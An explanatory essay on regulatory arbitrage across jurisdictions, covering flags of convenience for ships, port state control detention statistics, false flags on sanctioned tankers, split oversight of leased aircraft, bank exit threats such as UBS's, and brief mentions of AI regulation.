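# Regulatory arbitrage under shared international standards: ships, aircraft, banks and AI

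## How firms exploit differences between national rules

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule or a weaker enforcer while its substance stays much the same. A shipowner does this by registering a vessel in a country it never visits, and a bank by recording a trade in the accounts of a foreign subsidiary. Legal scholars have used the term since 1997, when Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, applied it to financial transactions designed to profit from differences between laws. In 2010 Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar, extended it to any deal whose structure exploits a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) presents both definitions and adds the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between arbitrage across jurisdictions and arbitrage across legal categories.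 Uber practises the second kind within one country when it classes its drivers as contractors instead of employees. With ships, aircraft and international banks, the arbitrage is across jurisdictions, and it is peculiar because the states concerned have usually agreed on the rule in advance.

### Why an agreed rule binds unevenly

A shared standard is a rule that several states agree on and that each must then put into its own law and enforce. The Paris Convention of 1919 on air navigation was a tighter arrangement, which made its technical annexes binding and allowed three-quarters of the votes to amend them. The United States and the Soviet Union, among others, declined to join. The Chicago Convention of 1944 lets a state opt out of a standard by notifying a difference from it, and by 2014 it had 191 parties. According to Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, the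 right to opt out arguably eroded uniformity but also helped to bring in nearly every state. Having a common standard therefore requires accepting some differences between national rules.

States that share a standard can differ in timing, content or enforcement. A timing gap exists while one state applies the standard and another does not yet, as when one financial centre brings in part of Basel III, the bank capital and liquidity standards agreed after the 2008 crisis, a few years before its rivals. A content gap exists when states apply the standard in different terms. France, for example, kept to an international age limit of sixty for airline pilots while British operators used older pilots. An enforcement gap exists when states have the same rule but differ in their will or capacity to apply it, as when only one of two states with the same inspection rule pays for inspectors.

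A timing gap closes by itself unless the slower state keeps postponing. In principle, anyone can find a content gap by comparing two statutes, but Ratajczyk reports that at the end of 2013 more than 70% of the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, still had no mechanism for identifying and notifying their own differences. Enforcement gaps are even harder to find because they do not appear in the text of the law. The European Union's AI Act has the same wording in every member state, which removes most of the content gap, but national authorities run the Act's "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programmes in which developers test AI systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that some developers may be drawn to the sandboxes they think are less strict.

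International agreement can make arbitrage easier. A firm cannot readily compare two countries' tax rates when their tax bases, accounting methods and enforcement all differ, so tax competition should be fiercest where governments have already harmonised most of the system. Radaelli (2004) takes this paradox from the tax literature in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*. Shared safety standards have a similar effect, and they often require states to recognise one another's certificates. Under the Chicago Convention, states accept one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet the minimum requirements. An aircraft certified by a lax authority can therefore use the same airports as one certified by a strict authority, until somebody checks whether it meets those requirements.

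### Moving, relabelling and threatening to leave

A firm that faces a stricter rule at home can move the activity itself to another country. For example, a manufacturer might close a plant in one country and open one in another, moving the jobs, the tax revenue and any hazard the plant poses.

A firm can also leave an activity where it is and change only its legal label, which changes the authority responsible for the hazard but not the hazard itself. An American corporation can choose the law of whichever state suits it, regardless of where it does business, and the chosen state earns charter fees, as an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, explains. A flag of convenience, the registration of a ship or aircraft in a state with which its owner or operator has little real connection, works on the same principle. Pollman gives two examples from technology. The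 founders of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, faced litigation in the Netherlands and sold the program to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific state that lacked a copyright law. Facebook changed its terms shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users.

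A firm can also stay put and use the threat of leaving to get a rule changed. UBS, the only global bank left in Switzerland since Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, has spent 2026 doing something close to this. The Swiss government wanted the bank to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with core capital, an increase of about $16 billion. At the end of August, a committee of the Council of States, one of parliament's two chambers, rejected the 100% requirement as too harsh (Kleinschmidt, 2026, *Bundesrats-Plan «zu hart»*). The full chamber settled on 90% in September. Within days, the bank's senior leaders revived talks about combining with a foreign bank, according to Hoffman (2026), in *UBS considers an exit from Switzerland*. In October the chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, told analysts that UBS was assessing its long-term ability to compete from Switzerland. Swissinfo's *UBS boss Ermotti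 makes clearest Swiss exit threat* reported his remarks alongside a warning from the bank employees' association that as many as 12,000 jobs could be lost if UBS left. *Lex UBS* (2026) reported that a committee of the other chamber, the National Council, also backed 90% on 24 November.

The timing suggests that the threat had little effect. Parliament made its one concession, from 100% to 90%, before Ermotti stated the threat most plainly, and the figure has not changed since. Earlier, quieter hints may still have contributed to the reduction, but people outside the committees cannot easily tell. AI companies have used the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight.

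### When leaving pays

A simple rule helps to sort the cases. It is an illustration and does not come from data. A firm moves when

S > K + L + P

where S is the saving from the lighter rule, K the cost of moving, L the revenue the firm loses because it can no longer sell where it used to, and P any added cost of finance, insurance or political trouble. The rule elaborates a remark of Fleischer's, which Pollman quotes, that such planning is rational so long as the regulatory savings outweigh the increase in transaction costs. All four amounts must cover the same period. Suppose they are in millions of dollars and the firm looks ten years ahead.

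| Case | S | K | L | P | K + L + P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its old market | 200 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 | Moves |
| A large market closes to it | 200 | 50 | 300 | 20 | 370 | Stays |
| A small market closes to it | 200 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 110 | Moves |
| The saving lasts three years out of ten | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 | Stays |

In the first case the firm gains a net 130 by leaving. In the second, a market-access rule reverses this result because it applies to anyone who sells or operates in a territory, wherever they are based. If the firm leaves and ignores the rule, it loses sales worth 300. If it leaves and complies to keep those sales, L stays at zero but most of S disappears, since the firm is again paying for the compliance it moved to avoid. The third case shows that any market worth less than 130 to this firm is too small to stop it from leaving, so a market-access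 rule is a stronger tool for the European Union or the United States than for a small state.

States have used the power to refuse entry in aviation for decades. A state can free itself from an international standard by filing a difference, but other states don't have to accept the result. France sometimes barred British operators from its airspace when one of the pilots was over sixty. The EU's list of banned airlines and the American programme for assessing foreign aviation authorities rely on the same power. It works only if the host regulator, the authority where the firm does business, learns of the breach and can shut the firm out.

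S need not shrink as more firms chase it, as Partnoy (2019) explains in *The Law of Two Prices*. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy the cheaper of two equivalent assets and sell the more expensive one until the prices match. Suppose a bank holding a $100 share must keep extra capital against it at a cost of 1%, while an equivalent derivative carries half that charge. The share then costs the bank $101 and the derivative $100.50. Trading cannot remove the 50-cent difference because it comes from the law, so it lasts until a political process changes the law. A content or enforcement gap can therefore stay profitable for years, but a timing gap runs out, which is why the move in the table's last row fails.

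Relabelling lowers K. If a new flag or a new booking entity reduced K from 50 to 5, the total cost in that last row would fall to 25, so even a three-year saving of 60 would be worth having. Moving real operations is expensive because of what Pollman calls bundling: a firm can seldom choose one of a country's laws without also taking on its other laws, its workforce and its investors, and sometimes losing brand value at home. The political consequences can be serious too. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in the company's most valuable European market, partly because companies in the group had used software to evade regulators in other jurisdictions. Uber won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter term than normal and after accepting new oversight.

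Threats to leave can work because the firm knows its own K, L and P better than the regulator does. A bank that would save 200 but lose 370 by leaving has no reason to go, but it can still threaten to. If the government guesses wrongly whether the bank would leave, it either gives up a sound rule or loses the bank.

### Race to the bottom or useful pressure

How governments respond has long been disputed. One view is that they enter a race to the bottom, in which states keep loosening their rules for fear of losing business to each other. Radaelli describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with two states and, again, invented numbers, each state scores 3 if both keep strict rules. If one loosens, it attracts the other's firms and scores 4, while the other drops to 1. If both loosen, firms have no reason to move, the protection from strict rules is lost, and each state scores 2.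 Each state does better by loosening whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The remedy is to agree on minimum standards, which is the purpose of many shared standards. But an enforcement gap lets states resume the race by allowing firms to operate below the agreed minimum.

The opposing view draws on the work of the economist Charles Tiebout. It holds that governments competing for firms and residents learn which of their rules do more harm than good, because a state that keeps a bad rule loses business until it repeals it. On this view, harmonisation protects bad rules from comparison. Radaelli notes that the argument assumes, among other things, full mobility, good information about each jurisdiction and a wide choice of places to go, and finds these conditions rare even in integrated markets. The argument also seems stronger for company law, where shareholders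 bear much of the effect of the law their firm chooses, though even there critics complain that states pander to managers. It seems weaker for ship registration, because the people whose coast an oil tanker pollutes had no part in choosing its flag.

Competition can also push standards up. When a large market raises its standard, exporting countries may follow to keep selling there, which the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect. Radaelli judged in 2004 that the evidence favoured Vogel's account over the race to the bottom, but found both firms and governments less responsive than either model assumes. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed work on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and applied a stricter test. For a race to occur, firms must cross borders because of differences in regulation, and governments must set their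 rules to influence those moves. The survey found both conditions together only in rare circumstances. Olney (2013), a serious exception, found that looser employment protection drew in more foreign investment, especially of the more mobile kinds, and that countries undercut one another's labour standards. That result may not carry over to ship inspection or bank capital, because rules on dismissal directly affect the cost of labour.

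Even strong evidence that firms migrate and states loosen their rules would not settle which view is right, since both predict it. The consequences are better evidence. If a state drops a rule and accidents, bank failures or losses to outsiders stay where they were, the rule mostly added cost and the pressure to drop it did some good. If harm rises and falls on people who had no part in the bargain, the race argument fits. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Taboada describes a quicker test, based on share prices, from work with Andrew Karolyi. When banks from strict countries buy banks in lenient ones, a rise in value on the announcement suggests an escape from needlessly costly rules, and a fall suggests value-destroying risk. However, a bank that expects taxpayers to cover its losses may also be worth more to its shareholders, so a higher price does not show that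 the public is safe.

All of this assumes that the firm moved because of the rule in question, but places with light safety rules often have low taxes and wages too. Suppose the saving of 200 consists of 150 in tax, 40 in wages and 10 from weaker safety rules, against costs of 70. If safety rules were equal, the firm would still save 190 and leave, whereas if taxes were equal, it would save only 50 and stay. Anyone who blamed the safety rules for the move would advise the home state to weaken its protections, and the state would lose both the protections and the firm. This mistake is a real risk, because the studies of environmental rules that Radaelli reviews found little effect on where companies invest, while labour costs, access to markets and an existing industrial base did matter.

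Researchers can do better by controlling for the other motives, as Karolyi and Taboada did, or by finding a date when one rule changed but taxes and wages did not. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) takes the second approach to sales of digital tokens, which no shared standard covered. American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, Europe made no comparable change at the time, and issuers could relocate at little cost, so a sudden shift of sales towards Europe would point to the American action. Such a shift could still have other explanations, as the paper acknowledges, and token sales were also booming worldwide in 2017.

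## Ships under open registries

Every merchant ship on an international voyage needs a nationality. The state that grants it, called the flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety, crew and pollution. Until the twentieth century, the flag state was usually the owner's country. An open registry is a national register that accepts foreign-owned ships, so a ship can change its flag state while keeping the same owner, manager, crew and trade route.

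### How foreign registration grew

Open registration took hold in Panama in the 1920s. In 1922 the American owners of two liners, the *Resolute* and the *Reliance*, moved them to the Panamanian flag, partly to keep serving alcohol, which Prohibition had banned on American ships. Other owners followed for cheaper crews and lighter inspection. After war broke out in 1939, the US government encouraged the practice because Panamanian-flagged ships could carry supplies to Britain when American law barred American ships from the war zone.

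Liberia's registry was a business from the start. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, set up a company that helped to draft the Liberian maritime code of 1948 and took a share of the fees. The first ship, a tanker controlled by the Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos, joined in 1949, and within twenty years Liberia had the world's largest registered merchant fleet. Seafarers' unions and European shipowners used the pejorative term "flags of convenience" for such registrations. American owners preferred "flags of necessity", arguing that they could not compete while paying American wages.

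A British inquiry into shipping in 1970 identified six features of open registries, which SafeSeas, a research network on maritime security, reproduces. Foreigners may own and crew the ships, joining is easy, and taxes are low or absent. The state is small and does not need the ships itself, but small fees on a large tonnage add substantially to its income. It lacks both the power and the administration to enforce international rules, and does not wish to control the ships. Port inspections now show that this last feature fits some open registries much better than others.

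Foreign-flagged ships made up about 22% of the world's carrying capacity in 1970 and make up more than 70% now. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, a statistical page from the UN's trade and development body, gives the size of each register on 1 January 2026 in deadweight tons, the weight that ships can carry. Of about 2.5 billion tons worldwide, Liberia had 447 million (roughly 18%), Panama 350 million (14%) and the Marshall Islands 318 million (13%). With Singapore and Hong Kong, they held 58%. The big owners are based elsewhere, with Greek companies owning 397 million tons, Chinese companies 377 million and Japanese companies 243 million.

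Even the registry can be outside the flag state. A private company, LISCR, runs Liberia's from an office in Virginia. Most flag-of-convenience registries are private companies based outside the country whose flag they sell, and they typically share the profits with its government, according to *Flags of Convenience* by the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a coalition that campaigns against scrapping ships on South Asian beaches.

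### The genuine link

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. Article 94 requires the state to keep a register, have qualified surveyors examine its ships, ensure that masters and officers are competent, apply the generally accepted international rules on construction, equipment and crewing, and investigate serious accidents. A state that believes another is neglecting these duties may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate, but the convention created no body to check that it does.

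Article 91 adds that "there must exist a genuine link" between the state and the ship. The phrase comes from the 1958 High Seas Convention, and neither treaty defines it. It could mean that nationals must own the ship or work on it, or only that the state must be able to control it.

Guinea invoked the "genuine link" requirement in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 1999. The *Saiga* was a small tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer, a Ukrainian crew and the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. A Guinean patrol arrested it in 1997. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that it had no duty to recognise the ship's nationality because no genuine link existed. The tribunal held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively,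 and does not supply criteria for other states to challenge a registration. Guinea had to pay about $2.1 million. Since the ruling, a state that objects to a ship's flag cannot easily disregard it and has to find a fault with the ship itself.

Governments had already tried to fill the gap by treaty. During the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries pressed at the United Nations for an end to open registries, hoping that some of the ships would move to their own flags. The resulting compromise, the 1986 Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, required each state to reserve a part in either the ownership or the crewing of its ships for its own nationals, but it let the state choose which and set no percentage for either. Even this weak convention never entered into force, because it needed forty states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only about fifteen joined.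 The open registries and the main shipowning countries held most of the world's tonnage but had little reason to join, since the registries stood to lose customers and the shipowning countries stood to lose cheap registration.

Tonnage gives registries influence over other shipping treaties too. Safety and pollution conventions at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, commonly take effect only when states with a set share or amount of the world fleet have ratified them. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform complains that this lets shipowners choose which states have power to regulate them, and accuses Panama and the Marshall Islands of helping to weaken the rules on ship recycling. A shipowner adds to a registry's influence simply by joining it, without having to threaten to leave as a bank would.

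### Inspection in port

A ship in a foreign port is under the port state's jurisdiction, whatever flag it flies. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to use this power together, four years after the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, now has 28 members, including Canada and Russia, though the other members suspended Russia in 2022. Similar agreements cover Asia and the Pacific, the Black Sea and other regions.

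Port state control starts with a shared database that assigns each ship a risk profile based on factors such as age, type, flag and inspection record. Officers inspect high-risk ships more often. In an inspection, an officer boards, reads the certificates and walks round the ship. If something seems wrong, the officer examines it in more detail and records each deficiency. With most deficiencies, the ship can sail once the crew has fixed them or agreed a date for doing so. If the ship is unsafe, the officer detains it until the owner has made repairs, or lets it go only as far as a named repair yard. A ship can lose access to ports throughout the region if it is detained several times, leaves port despite a detention, or fails to arrive at the repair yard.

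Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained the ship in 688, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 3.86% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024, and higher than before the pandemic. Bans rose from 15 to 19.

Each year the Paris Memorandum also sorts flags into White, Grey and Black Lists, using three years of results. It allows for chance by setting two limits on the number of detentions:

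upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections, p is the tolerated detention rate of 7%, and z is 1.645, for 95% confidence. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List, and one in between goes on the Grey List. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025. Seven per cent of that is 401, and the margin is about 32 either way, so the limits are 433 and 369. Inspectors detained Panamanian ships 338 times, so Panama is on the White List that took effect in July 2026.

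The table gives results for a selection of flags, with rates calculated from the Paris MoU's counts.

| Flag | Inspections 2023–25 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0.0% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
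| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Ships flagged in Malta and the Marshall Islands are detained about as often as British ships, while the rates for Tanzania and Cameroon are roughly ten times higher. Small size does not explain the difference, since the Cayman Islands had no detentions. The ten flags on the Black List account for about 5% of inspections and a fifth of detentions. The three largest registries together had 781 detentions, nearly twice as many as those ten flags, because they have so many ships.

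A place on the White List is a modest achievement, because it requires a detention rate convincingly below 7% and the average is not much above 4%. Panama has a higher detention rate than South Korea but a better listing, because its rate is based on thousands of inspections and is therefore more certain than South Korea's, which is based on 219. The type of ship also matters. In 2025 inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they visited and 1.4% of the gas carriers, so a register full of old coasters would do worse than one with mostly new gas carriers, even if both governments were equally careful.

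### Exclusion and higher standards

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the American political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre offered an explanation for the better results. Open registries attract owners by being cheap, but a cheap flag is worth little if ships that fly it cannot enter good ports, sell their catch or get dockers to unload them. DeSombre argued that where states or unions could shut out substandard ships and admit the rest, registries that wanted access raised their standards. Those standards stayed below those of the strictest national registers, and the outcome was closer to a race to the middle than to the bottom. Under the decision rule given earlier, deterrence has to come from lost access because changing flag costs almost nothing.

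The Paris system is designed so that a registry's record affects how much delay its customers face. Only ships whose flag is on the White List and has gone through an IMO audit can qualify for the low-risk profile, which allows longer gaps between inspections. Direct pressure on registries has also worked. SafeSeas reports that Cambodia closed its register to foreign ships after pressure from the European Union, and that Tonga tightened its own after pressure from the United States.

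Panama is a recent test of DeSombre's argument. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that the registry had removed ships carrying sanctioned oil and imposed age limits while it was still on the Paris Grey List, and that its fleet shrank by 1.9%. Going by Paris MoU figures, inspectors detained about 7% of the Panamanian ships they visited in 2023, 5.2% in 2024 and 5.4% in 2025. This fits DeSombre's argument, but the US government also wanted the sanctioned ships removed, and a former chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission praised Panama for removing Iranian ones.

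A register can improve without ships improving overall, though, because an owner whose old tanker Panama no longer wants can move it to another flag. The Paris MoU reports fewer low-performing flags than before the pandemic but a higher detention rate for all ships, and inspectors have found no single kind of deficiency that accounts for the rise. Exclusion seems to have improved the registries that want access more than it has improved the fleet as a whole.

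Owners can also switch flags before sending a ship to the scrapyard, when a good flag is no longer useful because the ship has no more ports to visit. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform found that Saint Kitts and Nevis, Comoros and Palau, all now on the Paris Black List, are far more popular for last voyages than for working ships. These registries sell cheap, short registrations for last voyages and do not require the buyer to set up a shell company. Owners can therefore avoid a recycling rule that binds only flag states by switching flags just before it would apply.

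### Wages and accountability

Seafarers' unions have never thought that safety inspections address their main complaint. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which listed 42 flags of convenience in 2022, objects that these registries let owners hire from whichever country has the lowest wages. It says the registries compete for business by cutting fees and regulation, which it calls a "rush to the bottom". It also objects that a seafarer with a grievance may face an owner hidden behind a shell company and a flag state with no interest in identifying that owner. The federation can also exclude ships, because dockers in affiliated unions can refuse to handle them, and it has used this power to win collective agreements on vessels whose flag states don't require any.

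The worst form of the problem is abandonment, in which an owner stops paying the crew and supplying the ship, and leaves both where they are. The IMO and the International Labour Organization recorded 409 new cases in 2025, well above any earlier year, according to LISCR's account of an IMO Legal Committee meeting in April 2026. Many of the ships lacked the insurance that the Maritime Labour Convention requires for abandonment. Some flag states removed ships from their registers while cases were still open. The committee considered that a state keeps the responsibilities it had before removing the ship, but this does little to help the crew if nobody enforces them.

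The registries reply that the problem is poor compliance, whether a flag is open or national. Liberia made this argument at the same meeting, blaming "Flags of Non-Compliance". The Liberian Registry's *Largest Flag Worldwide* claims the highest standards of safety and responsive service to owners, and The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes the growth of the largest registries to compliance, predictable prices and White List performance. Shipowners agree. Their trade body, the International Chamber of Shipping, scores flags against 19 criteria, and MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had at most one negative mark.

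On safety, the large registries have the stronger argument, and the Paris figures support them independently of the owners' table. That table is weaker evidence because it comes from the registries' customers and gives credit for ratifying conventions as well as for inspection results. On pay, the two sides are addressing different questions. In a late 2024 campaign on wages and employment contracts, Paris inspectors detained 30 of 3,863 ships (0.78%) for faults of that kind. This suggests that most crews who reach European ports have a proper contract and get what it promises. It does not answer the union's objection that the promised wage is low because the owner could shop for both the flag and the crew.

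### False flags and sanctioned tankers

Port inspectors can check only ships that come into port. Tankers that carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in breach of Western sanctions have mostly lost access to European ports already, so the threat of exclusion has little effect on them. The Paris MoU warns that possibly substandard ships now pass along its members' coasts without calling anywhere in the region.

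Many of these ships still want a flag, because on the high seas a ship with a nationality is normally under the authority of its flag state alone. Some change registry repeatedly to stay ahead of enforcement, which is called flag hopping. Others fly a false flag, claiming the nationality of a state that has not registered them. This is fraud, whereas a flag of convenience is lawful. Criminals set up convincing websites for registries that do not exist and sell forged certificates. Landlocked Kyrgyzstan is among the victims, and The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag* reported that it warned the IMO about ships using its flag.

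The IMO's database listed 587 falsely flagged ships in November 2026, up from 529 in April, and nearly 40 states had reported misuse of their flags (Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). The maritime data company Windward counts only tankers broadcasting a fraudulent flag. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* gives Windward's count as 285 at the end of 2025 and 290 in the first quarter of 2026, with 88% of the 290 linked to Western sanctions. Windward put the whole shadow fleet, the ships working in sanctioned trades, at more than 2,100. Its count of fraudulently flagged tankers was almost flat over the one quarter it covers, while the IMO's total rose. Part of that rise may come from better reporting, because the IMO adds a ship when somebody reports it.

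Flag states have responded mainly by removing ships from their registers. Panama did so, and in June 2026 Cameroon, under pressure from the European Union, decided to deregister and penalise several ships linked to the Russian trade. Raoul Sumo Tayo, an analyst at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, doubts this will be enough. He argues in allAfrica's *Cameroon* (2026) that gaps in technology and capacity leave the register open to the same networks. Deregistration also doesn't stop a ship from sailing, and its owner can look for another flag, real or forged.

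The IMO tried to make that second step harder with its *Guidelines on the registration of ships* (2026), which its Legal Committee approved in April 2026, a year ahead of schedule. The guidelines advise registries to verify who owns a ship, check its permanent identification number, screen the parties against sanctions lists and demand proof that the previous registry has deleted the ship. For provisional registration, a registry may accept a certificate of ownership and freedom from debts and defer the proof of deletion, so a ship can still register quickly without that proof. The guidelines are voluntary, so a registry that is careless or wants the fees can ignore them. LISCR also records that delegations never fully agreed on the references to national sanctions.

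European governments have begun to act at sea. Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention allows a warship to board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. Operation Atalanta, the EU's naval mission in the Indian Ocean, first used this power on 1 December 2026, when it boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, inspected its papers and confirmed that it was stateless. France and Britain called a meeting in Paris for 4 December to consider more boardings. The research group CREA believes that the European crackdown is getting results, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*.

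Navies can board ships that port inspection misses, but this takes a warship for each tanker and works best against ships flying a forged flag. A tanker with a valid registration from a lax state is still protected by its flag, as the *Soufia 1* turned out not to be. Lawyers also disagree about what a navy may do after establishing that a ship is stateless. Article 110 allows it to board the ship and check its documents, but does not address whether it may then seize the ship.

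## Aircraft registered in states that do not inspect them

An aircraft has a nationality, as a ship does, and its owner can often choose it. A leasing company in Dublin may own a jet that is registered in Bermuda, flies for a Moscow airline and never lands in Bermuda. Unlike the law of the sea, aviation law makes one state responsible for the aircraft and another for the airline. This causes little trouble when both authorities do their jobs and talk to each other, but when they don't, each may assume that the other has inspected the aircraft.

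### The State of Registry and the State of the Operator

Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it (Article 17), and it cannot be validly registered in two states at once (Article 18). The registering state, called the State of Registry, certifies that the aircraft is airworthy (Article 31) and issues or validates the crew's licences (Article 32). Other states must recognise both the airworthiness certificate and the licences (Article 33).

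The convention contains almost nothing about airlines, but its technical annexes give duties to the State of the Operator, the state that certifies the airline flying the aircraft. An airline needs an air operator certificate from that state before it can carry passengers or cargo for pay. The state then supervises the airline's flights, crew training and maintenance arrangements.

The table shows who has each duty by default, and which duties the two states can transfer under Article 83 bis, a later amendment to the convention.

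| Duty | Responsible by default | Transferable under Article 83 bis |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and nationality | State of Registry | No |
| Certificate of airworthiness | State of Registry | Yes |
| Crew licences | State of Registry | Yes |
| Radio licence | State of Registry | Yes |
| Making the aircraft obey the rules of the air | State of Registry | Yes |
| Air operator certificate and supervision of flights | State of the Operator | Not needed |

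When an airline flies aircraft from its own country's register, one authority has the duties of both the State of Registry and the State of the Operator. Leasing can divide these duties between two countries. In a dry lease, the airline rents an aircraft without a crew, and the airline's own state is always the State of the Operator. In a wet lease, the aircraft comes with a crew and usually stays under its owner's operator certificate, though the contract can put it under the airline's instead. An airline that dry-leases aircraft from three countries therefore deals with one State of the Operator and three States of Registry, each with its own version of the standards.

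In a study of such arrangements for its governing council, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2005) described "a cascade of States", each with a share of the responsibility for one flight. A State of Registry may accept another state's airworthiness certificate instead of issuing its own, which adds another authority. When one state validates a pilot's licence from another, it can also lose track of limits on the original licence, such as which types of aircraft the pilot may fly. ICAO's audits had found problems of this kind.

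### Why an aircraft can go uninspected

An airworthiness certificate records a judgement made on a particular date. Parts wear out and airlines postpone repairs, so the authority that issued the certificate has to keep checking the aircraft and its maintenance records. If the aircraft operates on another continent, the authority must send inspectors abroad or find someone there to inspect it. A small register funded by fees has little reason to spend them on these checks. The State of the Operator may have inspectors at the right airport, but it cannot renew or withdraw the certificate.

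An aircraft can operate far from the state that registered it. *Flags of convenience in civil aviation*, a set of case studies by the International Transport Workers' Federation from about 2014, traces a Boeing 737 registered in Slovenia. The aircraft came from the Turkish cargo airline MNG to its Slovenian subsidiary, Solinair, and in 2011 it flew in the colours of a company based in the Canary Islands. DHL's South African division then hired it on a wet lease, and a Nigerian airline operated it out of Lagos. The federation relied mainly on secondary sources and did not show that anything was wrong with the aircraft. But if Slovenia was still responsible for its airworthiness, Slovenian inspectors had to supervise a cargo jet in Nigeria.

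ICAO's study divided aircraft under flags of convenience into two broad groups. Some are registered abroad for fiscal reasons, such as lower tax, and others to take advantage of a system with little or no economic or technical oversight. The first group need not be dangerous if the states involved agree on who inspects the aircraft. The study treated the second group as the major safety problem, and according to the transport workers' federation, ICAO considers "flag of convenience" an appropriate term only for that group.

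However, an aircraft registered abroad to save tax can go just as long without an inspection as one registered abroad to avoid inspectors. The study itself called the position of the fiscal group "far from satisfactory", because numerous aircraft of all types were still under split oversight. No one could rely on the average state of registry to make up for its distance from the aircraft, either. Between March 1999 and July 2004, ICAO audited 181 states and found that considerable numbers fell short on crew licensing, aircraft operations or airworthiness. When its auditors went back, many of the significant faults remained.

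Inspection on arrival, which has done much to improve the large ship registries, is a weaker check on aircraft. Article 16 of the convention lets any state search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs and examine its documents. But a valid airworthiness certificate does not prove that the aircraft is fit to fly, because the certificate normally stays in force when something breaks. Operating rules forbid the airline to fly until it has made the repair, but an inspector may learn nothing about the fault from the papers. In 2005 the inspector might also have been unable to tell which state supervised the airline, because no international rule required a copy of the operator certificate on board. ICAO's study suggested requiring a copy and limiting each aircraft to one operator certificate at a time.

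Arms traffickers have used registers of the kind that worried ICAO most. In December 2000 a UN panel of experts on Sierra Leone described aircraft that carried Liberian registration marks but operated from other countries, beyond the reach of Liberian inspectors. In March 2001 the Security Council told Liberia to ground the aircraft on its register until it had updated the register and disclosed who owned each aircraft. Later UN panels traced some of the same operators to other African registers. Liberia's ship registry now has a good inspection record, so a state's reputation in one kind of registration is a poor guide to its performance in another.

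The European Union's list of banned airlines, in use since 2006, gives it a further defence against poor oversight abroad.

### Transferring duties under Article 83 bis

The simplest remedy is to give the duties to the state that can inspect the aircraft. ICAO's members adopted Article 83 bis for this purpose in 1980, but it did not take effect until 1997, when enough of them had ratified it. When an airline leases, charters or swaps an aircraft across a border, the State of Registry may transfer some or all of the four transferable duties in the table to the State of the Operator, under an agreement that specifies the aircraft and the duties. Once the two states have registered the agreement with ICAO or notified other states directly, the State of Registry is no longer responsible for the duties it transferred, and other states that have ratified the article must recognize the transfer.

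States do not have to use Article 83 bis. ICAO's study reported that 114 agreements were in force by March 2005, involving only 34 states. The study called the article an effective solution, limited because the agreements are voluntary, and urged states to use it more. ICAO's current web page, *Article 83 bis Repository*, lists the parties and non-parties to the amendment but gives no total for agreements, so growth since 2005 is hard to measure. A higher total would not prove much, because one agreement can cover a single aircraft or several hundred.

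States that are not party to the amendment are not bound to accept a transfer. If an aircraft's airworthiness certificate comes from its State of the Operator, an official there could still expect one from the State of Registry. Some of these states have written to ICAO to explain how they will treat such aircraft over their territory, and the repository includes their letters.

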